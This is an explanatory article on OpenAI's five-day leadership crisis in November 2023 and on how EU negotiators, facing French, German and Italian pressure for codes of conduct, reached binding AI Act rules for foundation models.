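# The OpenAI leadership crisis and the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models in late 2023

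## What happened at OpenAI, and how does the EU negotiate a law?

The OpenAI leadership crisis was a five-day struggle in November 2023 over who would run OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. By the following Wednesday he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving.

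During the same weeks, the European Union was trying to finish the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The talks had stalled over foundation models, the large AI models that products like ChatGPT run on. France, Germany and Italy wanted the developers of these models to follow codes of conduct, while the European Parliament wanted binding rules. Negotiators settled on binding rules on 8 December, three weeks after Sam Altman's dismissal. Some people had cited the OpenAI crisis when arguing about the law, which raises the question of whether it changed the result.

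### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it created a company under the nonprofit and let investors buy in. OpenAI (2019) described the terms: the first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board would control the company and put the mission ahead of investors' returns. The directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without consulting Microsoft, the largest investor. (The company has since simplified this structure. The nonprofit remained in control after a reorganisation in October 2025, as Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025).)

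On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These four removed Altman from his job and from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a review, the board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its work. The announcement gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board meant to remove Brockman as chairman but keep him as president. He resigned within hours.

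Murati then tried to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her too, as Metz reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (2023). The board chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive late on Sunday 19 November, California time. It was already Monday in Europe, and DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) gives that date for the announcement.

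The events of Monday 20 November decided the outcome. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and held rights to its existing technology, hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The staff could have moved to Microsoft too. In Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman later thanked Microsoft's executives for being ready to take everyone in.

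On the evening of 21 November in the United States, already 22 November in Europe, OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman to return under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back. Altman's return became formal on 29 November, when Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer on the board. Taylor promised an independent review. On 8 December, the day the AI Act negotiators finished, he announced that the board had picked two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

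The board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman. It lost the dispute because the staff were willing to leave and Microsoft was willing to employ them, and the board's legal control of the company could not prevent either.

### What outsiders knew that week

European politicians who reacted to these events had little information. The board refused to add details to its statement. In Fortune's *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023), published on 23 November, the Associated Press still called the exit "mostly unexplained". Some reporters described a rift between people who wanted to turn research into products quickly and people who worried about safety. On 22 November, others connected the dismissal with a secretive research project called Q*. An internal memo obtained by the news site Axios ruled out malfeasance, and Shear denied that a specific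 disagreement about safety had led to the decision.

Fuller accounts came much later. The WilmerHale review concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. In May 2024 Toner said publicly that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board.

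Nobody negotiating in Brussels in November 2023 could draw on any of this. They could see that the directors of the best-known AI company had dismissed its chief executive for reasons they would not explain, and that employees and an investor had reversed the decision within days. That is fairly good evidence that control of an AI company can change very quickly, and analysts interviewed by the Associated Press were already saying that governments should therefore set the rules. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI had grown careless about safety, a claim that rested that week on press reports citing unnamed insiders.

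### Foundation models and general-purpose AI models

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The Associated Press noted that the first draft dealt with AI that has a specific use and barely mentioned chatbots. That approach suits a program that sorts job applications, because a regulator can ask what the program is for and how much harm its mistakes would do. It is harder to apply to a foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or other firms can then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, for example, runs on the foundation model GPT-4, and another company might use the same model to build a legal research tool or a customer-service assistant. The developer cannot list every use in advance, and the company that builds the tool did not train the model and may know little about its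 faults.

Most people in the 2023 debate said "foundation model". The final law calls roughly the same thing a "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model. *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023), the Commission's announcement of the final deal, used this name for "large AI models" and gave GPT-4 as the example. The European Parliament's press release on the same deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also refers to GPAI *systems*, meaning what companies build on the models, such as ChatGPT.

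### How a proposal becomes law

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The proposal must then win approval in identical wording from the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the European Union, which represents the 27 national governments. The formal procedure allows up to three rounds of amendment, called readings, according to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. More than 85 percent of laws pass at the end of the first reading or the start of the second, largely because the institutions have already negotiated informally.

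Representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate EU laws in closed meetings called trilogues. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) traces them to the early 1990s and counts 973 between 2019 and 2024. Staff usually work on the technical points first and leave the political ones to the politicians. The negotiators use a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and a fourth for compromise wording, which they revise as they go. A deal is provisional until the Council and the Parliament each approve it. If members of Parliament amend the text at that stage, they have to negotiate with the Council again.

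The public sees little of these negotiations. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing what negotiators say, and an EU court has criticised the absence of detailed minutes. Much of what outsiders know about the AI Act talks therefore comes from leaked papers, specialist reporters and the participants themselves, who had reasons to present themselves well.

Each side has a mandate, a text that limits what its negotiators may accept. Parliament's mandate is the version of the law that a committee or the full chamber has voted for. A rapporteur, the member in charge of the proposal, leads Parliament's team, and "shadow" rapporteurs from other party groups take part.

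The presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's work for six months, negotiates on the Council's behalf. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023. Ministers normally give the presidency its first mandate by agreeing a "general approach", but the Council of the European Union's *Legislative transparency approach* lets a committee called Coreper do so when the calendar is tight. Coreper brings together the member states' ambassadors to the EU or, in the formation described in the Council's *Coreper I*, their deputies. National experts handle the technical side of a proposal and pass sensitive questions up to Coreper. If the talks move beyond the first mandate, the presidency asks the governments for a new one. Spain did this for the AI Act, and the member states approved its revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU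 Council confident of reaching an agreement*.

Governments can also circulate a non-paper. Teasdale (2012), in *Non-paper*, defines this as an informal document, usually without a named author, put forward in closed negotiations to help reach agreement on a contentious point. A government can use one to see how others react before committing itself. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy used a non-paper to argue for codes of conduct.

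### Who can block a deal

The Council must approve whatever the presidency agrees in a trilogue, and it votes on most laws by qualified majority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, this requires votes in favour from at least 55 percent of the member states (15 of the 27), and those states must contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

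The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) fixed the population shares for votes in 2023. Germany had 18.59 percent, France 15.16 percent and Italy 13.32 percent:

18.59 + 15.16 + 13.32 = 47.07

The other 24 states had 52.93 percent of the population, about twelve points short of the 65 percent they would need. If population were the only test, the three governments could have blocked any law.

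But a blocking minority must include at least four states, so France, Germany and Italy could not have blocked the AI Act by themselves, despite their size. They needed one more government to vote against it or abstain. Even Malta, with 0.12 percent of the EU's population, would have been enough.

The three countries did not all have to keep their position, either. France and Germany together had 33.75 percent of the EU's population. If Italy had dropped out, they would have needed two other states with about 5.6 million people between them, such as Denmark and any other member state. Germany would have been harder to replace. France and Italy had 28.48 percent and would have needed about 6.5 points more, which Romania and Belgium together could have supplied.

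Ministers vote only on a finished text, so this arithmetic was not tested in November, but it still mattered. A presidency takes a serious risk if it signs a deal that three of the largest governments reject when it cannot be sure that every other government will vote yes. It therefore has good reason to seek a mandate the three can accept before it returns to Parliament.

### The negotiators

Parliament's two lead negotiators, or co-rapporteurs, for the AI Act were Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe. Two parliamentary committees, Internal Market and Civil Liberties, handled the Act together. Members of Parliament do not take instructions from their governments, so Benifei could press for binding rules on foundation models while the Italian government opposed them.

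Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, spoke for the Commission. He had submitted the original proposal in 2021, according to European Interest's *Council approves the first worldwide rules on Artificial Intelligence*, so he had a stake in seeing it become law.

Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence, represented the Council presidency. She had to negotiate with Parliament over the text and with the other governments over how far she could go. Agence Europe reported that France, Germany and Italy were pressing the presidency to replace the rules for foundation models with codes of conduct.

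## What rules for foundation models were on the table before the crisis?

By 10 November 2023, a week before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, negotiators had already sketched most of the rules for foundation models that ended up in the AI Act. They had started from three very different official positions. The Commission had barely mentioned these models, the Council had put off deciding the details, and Parliament had written a full set of duties.

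### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission proposed regulating AI according to what people use it for. It would ban a few uses, impose strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, and set transparency rules or rely on voluntary compliance for some of the rest (Library of Congress, *European Union*, 2021). It expected no more than 5 to 15 percent of all AI applications to be high-risk (Kutterer, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

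The Commission's proposal put the duties on the company that placed a finished system on the market, much as product-safety law puts them on the manufacturer. A firm that only supplied the model inside the system had almost none. In recital 60, the Commission listed suppliers of "pre-trained models" among the third parties that "should cooperate, as appropriate" with system providers and the authorities. Recitals explain a law's purpose but are not binding by themselves, so a model developer could have ignored this one without risking a fine. According to Kutterer, the Commission assumed that makers of high-risk systems would get the information they needed from their suppliers.

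### The Council's position of December 2022

The governments changed their minds more than once. Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the rules. The next presidency, France, added a title that covered it. The Czech presidency kept the title but postponed the difficult part, and ministers adopted the result unanimously on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release.

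The note that put this text before ministers, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), explains that under the title, certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose AI systems, because another company might build one into a high-risk product. The requirements would not apply directly; the Commission would first consult, assess the likely impact and write an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation over which the governments would "keep the final say". Until then, a company like OpenAI could not have known what it had to do. Kutterer thinks this postponement avoided a clash between governments whose views were already diverging.

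The Council's text covered systems, and only in connection with high-risk uses. Kutterer points out that a developer could have escaped the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that already check product safety, would have enforced the rules. The highest fine in the Act was €30 million or 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). The governments set lower caps for small firms.

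### Parliament's mandate of June 2023

Parliament was slower, so its members had six months to watch ChatGPT spread before they settled their position. They adopted it on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (GALA, 2023).

Their new Article 28b applied to every provider of a foundation model, whatever the model's size and whatever customers did with it. It covered models offered through a paid interface, models built into a product and models released free as open source. Sidley, a law firm, and Kutterer describe the main duties. Each provider would have to:

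- look for harm that the model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety or rights, to the environment or to democratic institutions, reduce that risk, and document whatever it could not remove;
- test the model throughout its development, and design it for adequate performance, predictability and cybersecurity;
- check its training data for problems such as bias;
- write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that would build on the model;
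- work to improve energy efficiency;
- register the model in an EU database, which had to happen before release according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, would also have to disclose that AI had made the content, design their models not to generate illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

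Parliament did not classify foundation models as high-risk by default, so the Act's heaviest requirements would apply only if someone used a model for a high-risk purpose. National authorities would still handle most enforcement. Parliament raised the Act's maximum fine to €40 million or 7 percent of turnover, but this limit was not specific to foundation models.

### What OpenAI had asked for

OpenAI had been lobbying on the Act since at least June 2022, according to Commission documents that TIME magazine obtained through freedom of information requests and described in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). That month, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record, they were concerned that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. One official told TIME that the company "did not tell us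 what good regulation should look like".

In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page White Paper with more specific requests:

- The law should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT's model, as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI accepted that customers could put GPT-3 to high-risk uses.
- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI argued that the Act's labelling rules were enough.
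- Providers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
- Some uses in education and employment should not count as high-risk, for example drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a person to choose from.

Parliament's text gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. It left out the amendment about human-looking content, did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and created a separate category of foundation models with lighter duties. A spokesperson told TIME that OpenAI had supported that category. Lawmakers also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said closely matched the company's wishes.

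OpenAI's lobbying may not have caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply general-purpose systems to high-risk uses, not on those that build them. OpenAI said it had written to officials at their request.

OpenAI's public position was harder to determine. In May 2023 Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the warning. Leufer read the White Paper as a request to let the company regulate itself. This fairly describes one of its arguments, that OpenAI's existing safety measures should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. But the White Paper came a year before the proposal to put stricter duties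 on the most powerful models, so it is poor evidence of OpenAI's view of that proposal.

### The tiered approach of October 2023

By autumn, Parliament wanted the same duties for all foundation models, while the governments had agreed on no rules for models as such. On 17 October the Spanish presidency sent a possible compromise to the ambassadors in Coreper in a preparatory note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The news site Euractiv saw the note and reported on it, so outsiders could read about the plan a month before the crisis at OpenAI.

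Spain proposed a tiered approach. Every provider of a foundation model would have to document the model and its training, evaluate it with standard tests, and give the companies building on it the information they needed. Providers would also have to respect copyright holders' opt-outs from AI training and publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of "very capable" models would have three more duties. They would have to assess and reduce possible systemic risks, such as a threat to public health or large-scale disinformation that harms elections. They would also have to submit to regular red-teaming, in which outside testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A new AI Office would vet the testers and receive the results. Finally, independent auditors would check that providers met their transparency duties.

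The Spanish presidency suggested identifying very capable models by the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used to train them. It described this as a stand-in for capability, which nobody could yet measure well. It gave no figure but suggested that the threshold should match the best models expected in 2024 or 2025. A developer whose model reached the threshold would have to notify the AI Office and could try to show that the model was not very capable. In exceptional cases, such as after a warning from scientists, the Office could also put a model that fell below the threshold in the stricter tier.

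The note contained a separate proposal for general-purpose *systems* with very many users. Providers of systems above a suggested threshold of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users would also face outside red-teaming and risk assessment. Both figures were in brackets to show that they were not settled.

The AI Office would be part of the Commission and enforce the rules across the EU. It could demand documents, investigate, order corrections and, as a last resort, suspend a model. The note did not propose fines for breaking the new rules.

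The three institutions discussed this plan at the trilogue on 24 October. In an interview with Fleming-Jones the day before, Tudorache said of Parliament's rules for foundation models, "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears" (*EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*). He expected the institutions to argue about which models the rules should cover. The institutions made progress but needed another meeting on 6 December, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules and accepted stricter duties for the most powerful models, which mostly came from outside Europe.

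At the trilogue on 24 October, the negotiators found in the tiered approach a direction they could all work with, but the governments had not yet committed to it. Spain had asked the other governments only for early feedback, and there was no legal text yet. Officials were to draft one after the trilogue, and the presidency would then ask Coreper for a new mandate. Many later accounts say the institutions agreed on the approach that day, which somewhat overstates what happened.

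Companies also contested the details. In an October non-paper on the tiered approach, Google (2023) argued that any additional tier should depend on a model's performance across a broad range of capabilities. It wanted lawmakers to decide which risk they were addressing and then find measurements that track it.

### The drafts of early November

Spain turned the plan into legal text in a draft of 5 November, which kept the two tiers and called the upper one "high-impact" foundation models. All providers would have to document what their models could and could not do, and prove that they complied with copyright law. According to Taylor Wessing, providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in the EU's public database and assess their systemic risks.

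A second draft, on 7 November, dealt with enforcement. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes exclusive powers for the Commission to investigate and enforce certain duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint. The Commission could require a developer to give it access to the model and, unlike in the October plan, could impose sanctions or order a company to comply. High-impact models would undergo red-teaming by "internal or qualified external" teams, whereas the October plan had required outside testers. The draft also created a scientific panel, according to Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models*.

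Spain still needed a test for "high-impact". On 8 November the offices of Tudorache and Benifei sent other members of Parliament a first proposal, Euractiv reported. It contained four preliminary criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. Fixed thresholds let a developer work out in advance whether the stricter duties apply. The members were due to discuss the criteria on 9 November. By 10 November, opposition from France, Germany and Italy had halted the talks on foundation models.

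### What existed by 10 November

The table compares the main elements of the later rules with the proposals made before the talks stopped.

| Element | Position by 10 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Two tiers of duties | Proposed on 17 October and drafted on 5 November |
| Documentation for all models | In Parliament's June mandate and both Spanish plans |
| Public summary of training content | In Parliament's mandate for generative models; extended to all foundation models on 17 October |
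| Systemic-risk assessment for the top tier | Proposed on 17 October and drafted on 5 November |
| Outside testing | Required in the 17 October plan; one of two options on 7 November |
| Central enforcement by the Commission | Proposed on 17 October through an AI Office; exclusive powers drafted on 7 November |
| Compute criterion | Proposed on 17 October as a presumption that developers could challenge |
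| Agreed compute figure | None |
| Commission-approved code of practice as a way to prove compliance | Not in the 17 October plan |
| Exemption for open-source models | Not in the 17 October plan; Parliament's mandate covered them |

Spain and Parliament had already proposed some elements of the rules before the OpenAI crisis, so the crisis cannot have produced them. It could have helped those elements survive the three governments' opposition, or influenced the parts that had not yet been proposed.

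Little may have been left to invent, even for the missing compute figure. Kutterer cites a paper from July 2023 that had already suggested 10^26 operations as a simple way to identify potentially dangerous models. She reports that negotiators considered values from 10^21 to 10^26 before they chose 10^25. On 28 November, eleven days after Altman's dismissal, the presidency used 10^26 in a note to ambassadors (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It also used the note to ask governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk.

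Spain had already suggested a code in October. It wanted the developers of very capable models to meet, compare their methods and write a voluntary code of conduct for the Commission to endorse. The code would have helped them carry out a risk assessment that the law would require anyway. Under the 28 November note, a developer could formally show that it met its legal duties by following an approved code of practice, and one that declined would have to prove compliance by other means. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes to replace the legal duties.

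## What did France, Germany and Italy propose, and why?

France, Germany and Italy wanted the AI Act to rely on codes of conduct for foundation models, with no penalties at first for developers who broke them. Their officials rejected binding rules on 9 November 2023, eight days before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The non-paper with their proposal reached the press on 18 November, the day after the dismissal, so it matters when they wrote it.

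### The meetings of 9 and 10 November

On 9 November, officials from France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models, including the tiered approach that Spain had been drafting since October. They did so at a meeting of the Council's Telecom Working Party, where national officials prepare the governments' position on digital laws.

On Friday 10 November, staff from Parliament and the Spanish Council presidency held a technical meeting on the text. Spain could no longer count on the governments to back its drafts, and Parliament's side ended the meeting two hours early. Euractiv reported that day that the whole law was at risk. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), the opposition came first from France, which then gained German and Italian support.

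The three governments argued with other member states at a meeting on Thursday, and Parliament's staff encountered the result at a separate meeting on Friday. Some accounts merge the two. *Byte by byte*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, describes a single trilogue meeting where the three governments pushed against regulation and Parliament's negotiators walked away. But in trilogues, the presidency negotiates for all the governments.

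The objection predated both meetings. On 30 October, the three countries' economy ministers met in Rome with industry representatives. Their joint statement called for an "innovation-friendly and risk-based approach" (Italian Embassy in Paris, *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale (Roma, 30 ottobre)*). Robert Habeck, the German minister, added that rules should apply where specific risks arise in the use of AI.

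Work on the rest of the law continued. In *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, Mangin listed seven more technical meetings between 14 November and 4 December, and reported that negotiators had already agreed on penalties and on the duties of high-risk suppliers. On 15 November, two days before Altman lost his job, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, suggested a possible way around the three governments. Lawmakers could leave foundation models out of the text and let later implementing acts deal with them, though he said this was not the outcome he wanted.

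### What the non-paper proposed

Italy, France and Germany set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which is about two pages long. They supported the AI Act as a whole and thanked Spain for seeking a compromise, but proposed a different plan for foundation models.

The governments wrote that the risks of AI lie in how people apply it. They wanted to distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems and were willing to regulate the systems. Under this approach, the law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4 (Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*).

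France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct based on principles from the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries had negotiated voluntary commitments for AI developers. They also cited Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for AI systems outside the high-risk category. They opposed "un-tested norms" and a two-tier approach.

Every foundation model would need a model card, a document that describes what the model can do and where it fails. The governments suggested including the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended uses, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. Developers' existing best practices would guide the contents.

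The three governments suggested that a governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers used the model cards. They also wanted companies to have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code of conduct, and they wanted the body to make suspected violations public.

**Sanctions later, if at all.** The governments wanted no sanctions at first. Several things would have to happen before any could exist:

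1. An observation period would pass. The governments did not say how long it should last.
2. Observers would find and report repeated breaches of the code's transparency requirements.
3. The developers would fail to correct them.
4. Someone would analyse the failures and carry out an impact assessment.
5. The EU "could" then set up a system of sanctions.

Only breaches of transparency requirements counted. A developer that described a dangerous model accurately would have had nothing to fear from this procedure.

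The distance from Spain's drafts varied from one point to another:

| | Spanish plans, October and November | Non-paper |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Legal duty for every foundation model | Model card for every foundation model |
| Most capable models | Further duties, including systemic-risk assessment | No separate tier |
| Red-teaming | Required for the most capable models | Suggested as information for the model card |
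| Supervision | Commission could investigate and demand access to a model | Governance body could check model cards |
| Sanctions | Commission could impose them, under the 7 November draft | None at first |

The two sides were fairly close on documentation. They disagreed much more about whether an authority could make developers test their models and reduce the risks, or fine developers that failed to.

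### What "mandatory" could mean without sanctions

The governments called their plan "mandatory self-regulation". Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* dismisses the phrase as an oxymoron. The phrase is odd, but a law can require a company to do something and let it decide how.

The governments described the model card as the mandatory element. They may have meant that the AI Act would require every developer to publish one, while the industry decided what it should contain. A developer that published nothing would then be breaking the law but would not be fined. It would risk bad publicity, lost customers and, eventually, sanctions.

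Baker McKenzie, a law firm, and The Decoder, a technology news site, understood the plan differently. They described commitments that would bind only the companies that signed up, so a developer could have avoided them by not signing. This is a much weaker proposal, and it fits poorly with the governments' demand for a card for "each foundation model". The governments did not attach any legal wording that would settle the question.

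### When the governments wrote it

The non-paper is undated, but the file name of the leaked copy contains the date 18 November 2023. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the three governments circulated it that day, a Saturday. Rinke (2023) broke the story for Reuters the same day in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. Euractiv's article followed on 19 November and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) on 20 November.

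There is strong indirect evidence that the governments wrote the non-paper before Altman's dismissal, though no dated draft or official's account in these reports proves it. France and Germany had opposed the tiered approach for at least a week, and Italy had joined them by 9 November. The non-paper also repeats a passage almost word for word from the ministers' statement of 30 October, including the capital C in "Companies". The statement promised "reducing unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe’s ability to innovate".

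It is hard to believe that the non-paper was a response to the dismissal at OpenAI. News of the dismissal reached Europe on Friday evening, so officials in three capitals would have had to draft and approve a joint position by Saturday. In Germany alone, two ministries shared responsibility for the subject. The non-paper also never mentions OpenAI.

The three governments also had reasons unrelated to the crisis to circulate the paper that weekend. The Telecom Working Party was due to discuss foundation models on Tuesday 21 November. Germany was hosting a digital summit on Monday and Tuesday, and the German and Italian governments were to discuss AI in Berlin on Wednesday. So the three governments very probably drafted the paper before the crisis, and certainly held the position by then.

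### The case for codes

The ministers' most frequent argument was economic. Habeck said in Rome that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe as well as using it. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Rinke that Europe had to regulate applications, not technology, if it wanted to play in the "top AI league". In a written statement to the German parliament, Andrulis, the founder of the German developer Aleph Alpha, said that many European companies had to bear the cost of regulation with funding several orders of magnitude smaller. He added that customers were already raising future rules in contract negotiations.

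But Spain had aimed its strictest duties at the largest developers. Corporate Europe Observatory cites an estimate by The Future Society, a research and advocacy group, that about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, would fall into the top tier. Removing that tier would have helped the American competitors of European start-ups at least as much as the start-ups themselves.

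The Decoder reported that the three governments feared customers would trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the large, mostly American ones. Rinke's first version of the Reuters story also described commitments for both large and small providers. The leaked non-paper does not contain the argument about trust, which may have come from officials or from another version of the paper. The worry is reasonable, since meeting a strict standard can help sell a product. It supports giving all providers the same duties, but it has little bearing on whether those duties should be voluntary.

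The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. It cited Commission data showing that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put one AI-enabled product on the market under the Act. That figure concerns the rules for products, which the three governments wanted to keep, so freeing foundation model developers from their duties would not have reduced it. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy", according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023).

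The governments had a better case when they said the rules were untested. Spain itself had proposed training compute only as a stand-in for capability. The European AI Forum, an association of European AI organisations, joined Aleph Alpha and two other companies in rejecting this test in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). They argued that it would need constant updating, that developers could easily get around it, and that compute did not correlate with capability. The last claim is too strong, because more training compute tends to produce more capable models. They also defined the unit as operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed, while Spain wanted to count all the operations used in training.

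A code would have been easier to revise than a law. Google made a similar argument in October when it asked lawmakers to leave the choice of tests, models covered and safety measures to voluntary codes. But the governments' scheme was untested too. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, pointed out that even a minimal code would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, all of which Parliament already wanted in the law. Developers who could meet those requirements under a code could probably also meet them under the Act.

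Supporters' third argument was that a model without a use does not fit into any of the Act's risk categories. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, compared foundation models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November, the day before Altman's dismissal.

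Mistral's first model shows a problem with comparing a model to a programming language. Sifted reported in autumn 2023 that the model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama refused to do. Mensch said the model's answers were not a mistake. A developer's choices therefore affect what a model will do before any customer builds a product on it, whereas a programming language contains no bomb-making instructions for its designers to remove.

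### The case against codes

Critics objected that the plan would shift the burden to companies that build on foundation models. A firm that used GPT-4 to sort job applications would have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, while OpenAI would have to give it little more than a model card. The firm could test its own product, but it could not inspect the training data or retrain the model. Corporate Europe Observatory noted that large American companies had wanted this division of responsibility for some time. Minutes of a meeting in March 2023 record Microsoft asking the Commission to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The three governments used nearly the same words eight months later.

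The governments expected model cards to solve this problem by passing information down the value chain. Good information would help the smaller firm, but it would not give it the power to make a supplier fix a fault. The governments also left the contents of the cards largely to the suppliers' own best practice.

The other main objection was that nobody would enforce the codes. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) described the proposal as "lofty ethical principles" with no external check and no sanctions. This is slightly unfair, because the governments proposed a body that could check model cards and publish suspected violations, and they left open the possibility of sanctions. A company that sells to banks and hospitals also has reason to avoid a public warning.

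Still, each of these safeguards was optional or far off. The governance body had no stated power to demand documents or test a model. Much of the monitoring would have depended on reports from other companies, which rarely know how a developer trained or tested its model. The five steps to sanctions would probably have taken years, during which developers would have released several generations of models.

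The reaction in Parliament was hostile. One official told Euractiv anonymously, "This is a declaration of war." Voss publicly rejected the proposal, although he was on the centre-right and had opposed an earlier plan to classify systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk.

### Mistral and Cédric O

Many critics thought that two start-ups had shaped the governments' position. Mistral was founded in spring 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), it had 22 employees and met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after it was founded. President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. This is unusually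 direct testimony of influence, but Polu did not work for Mistral, and he did not mention the AI Act in the quoted remark.

Mistral's best-known advocate was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. According to Assemblée nationale records from 2026, he told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that he had co-founded the company. Meyer described him as the leader of its lobbying and a close ally of Macron. O helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. He also wrote that Parliament's rules would in practice ban European large language models. As a minister in 2022, he had taken a different view, saying that "we need more regulation" even if that made Europe's rules differ from America's.

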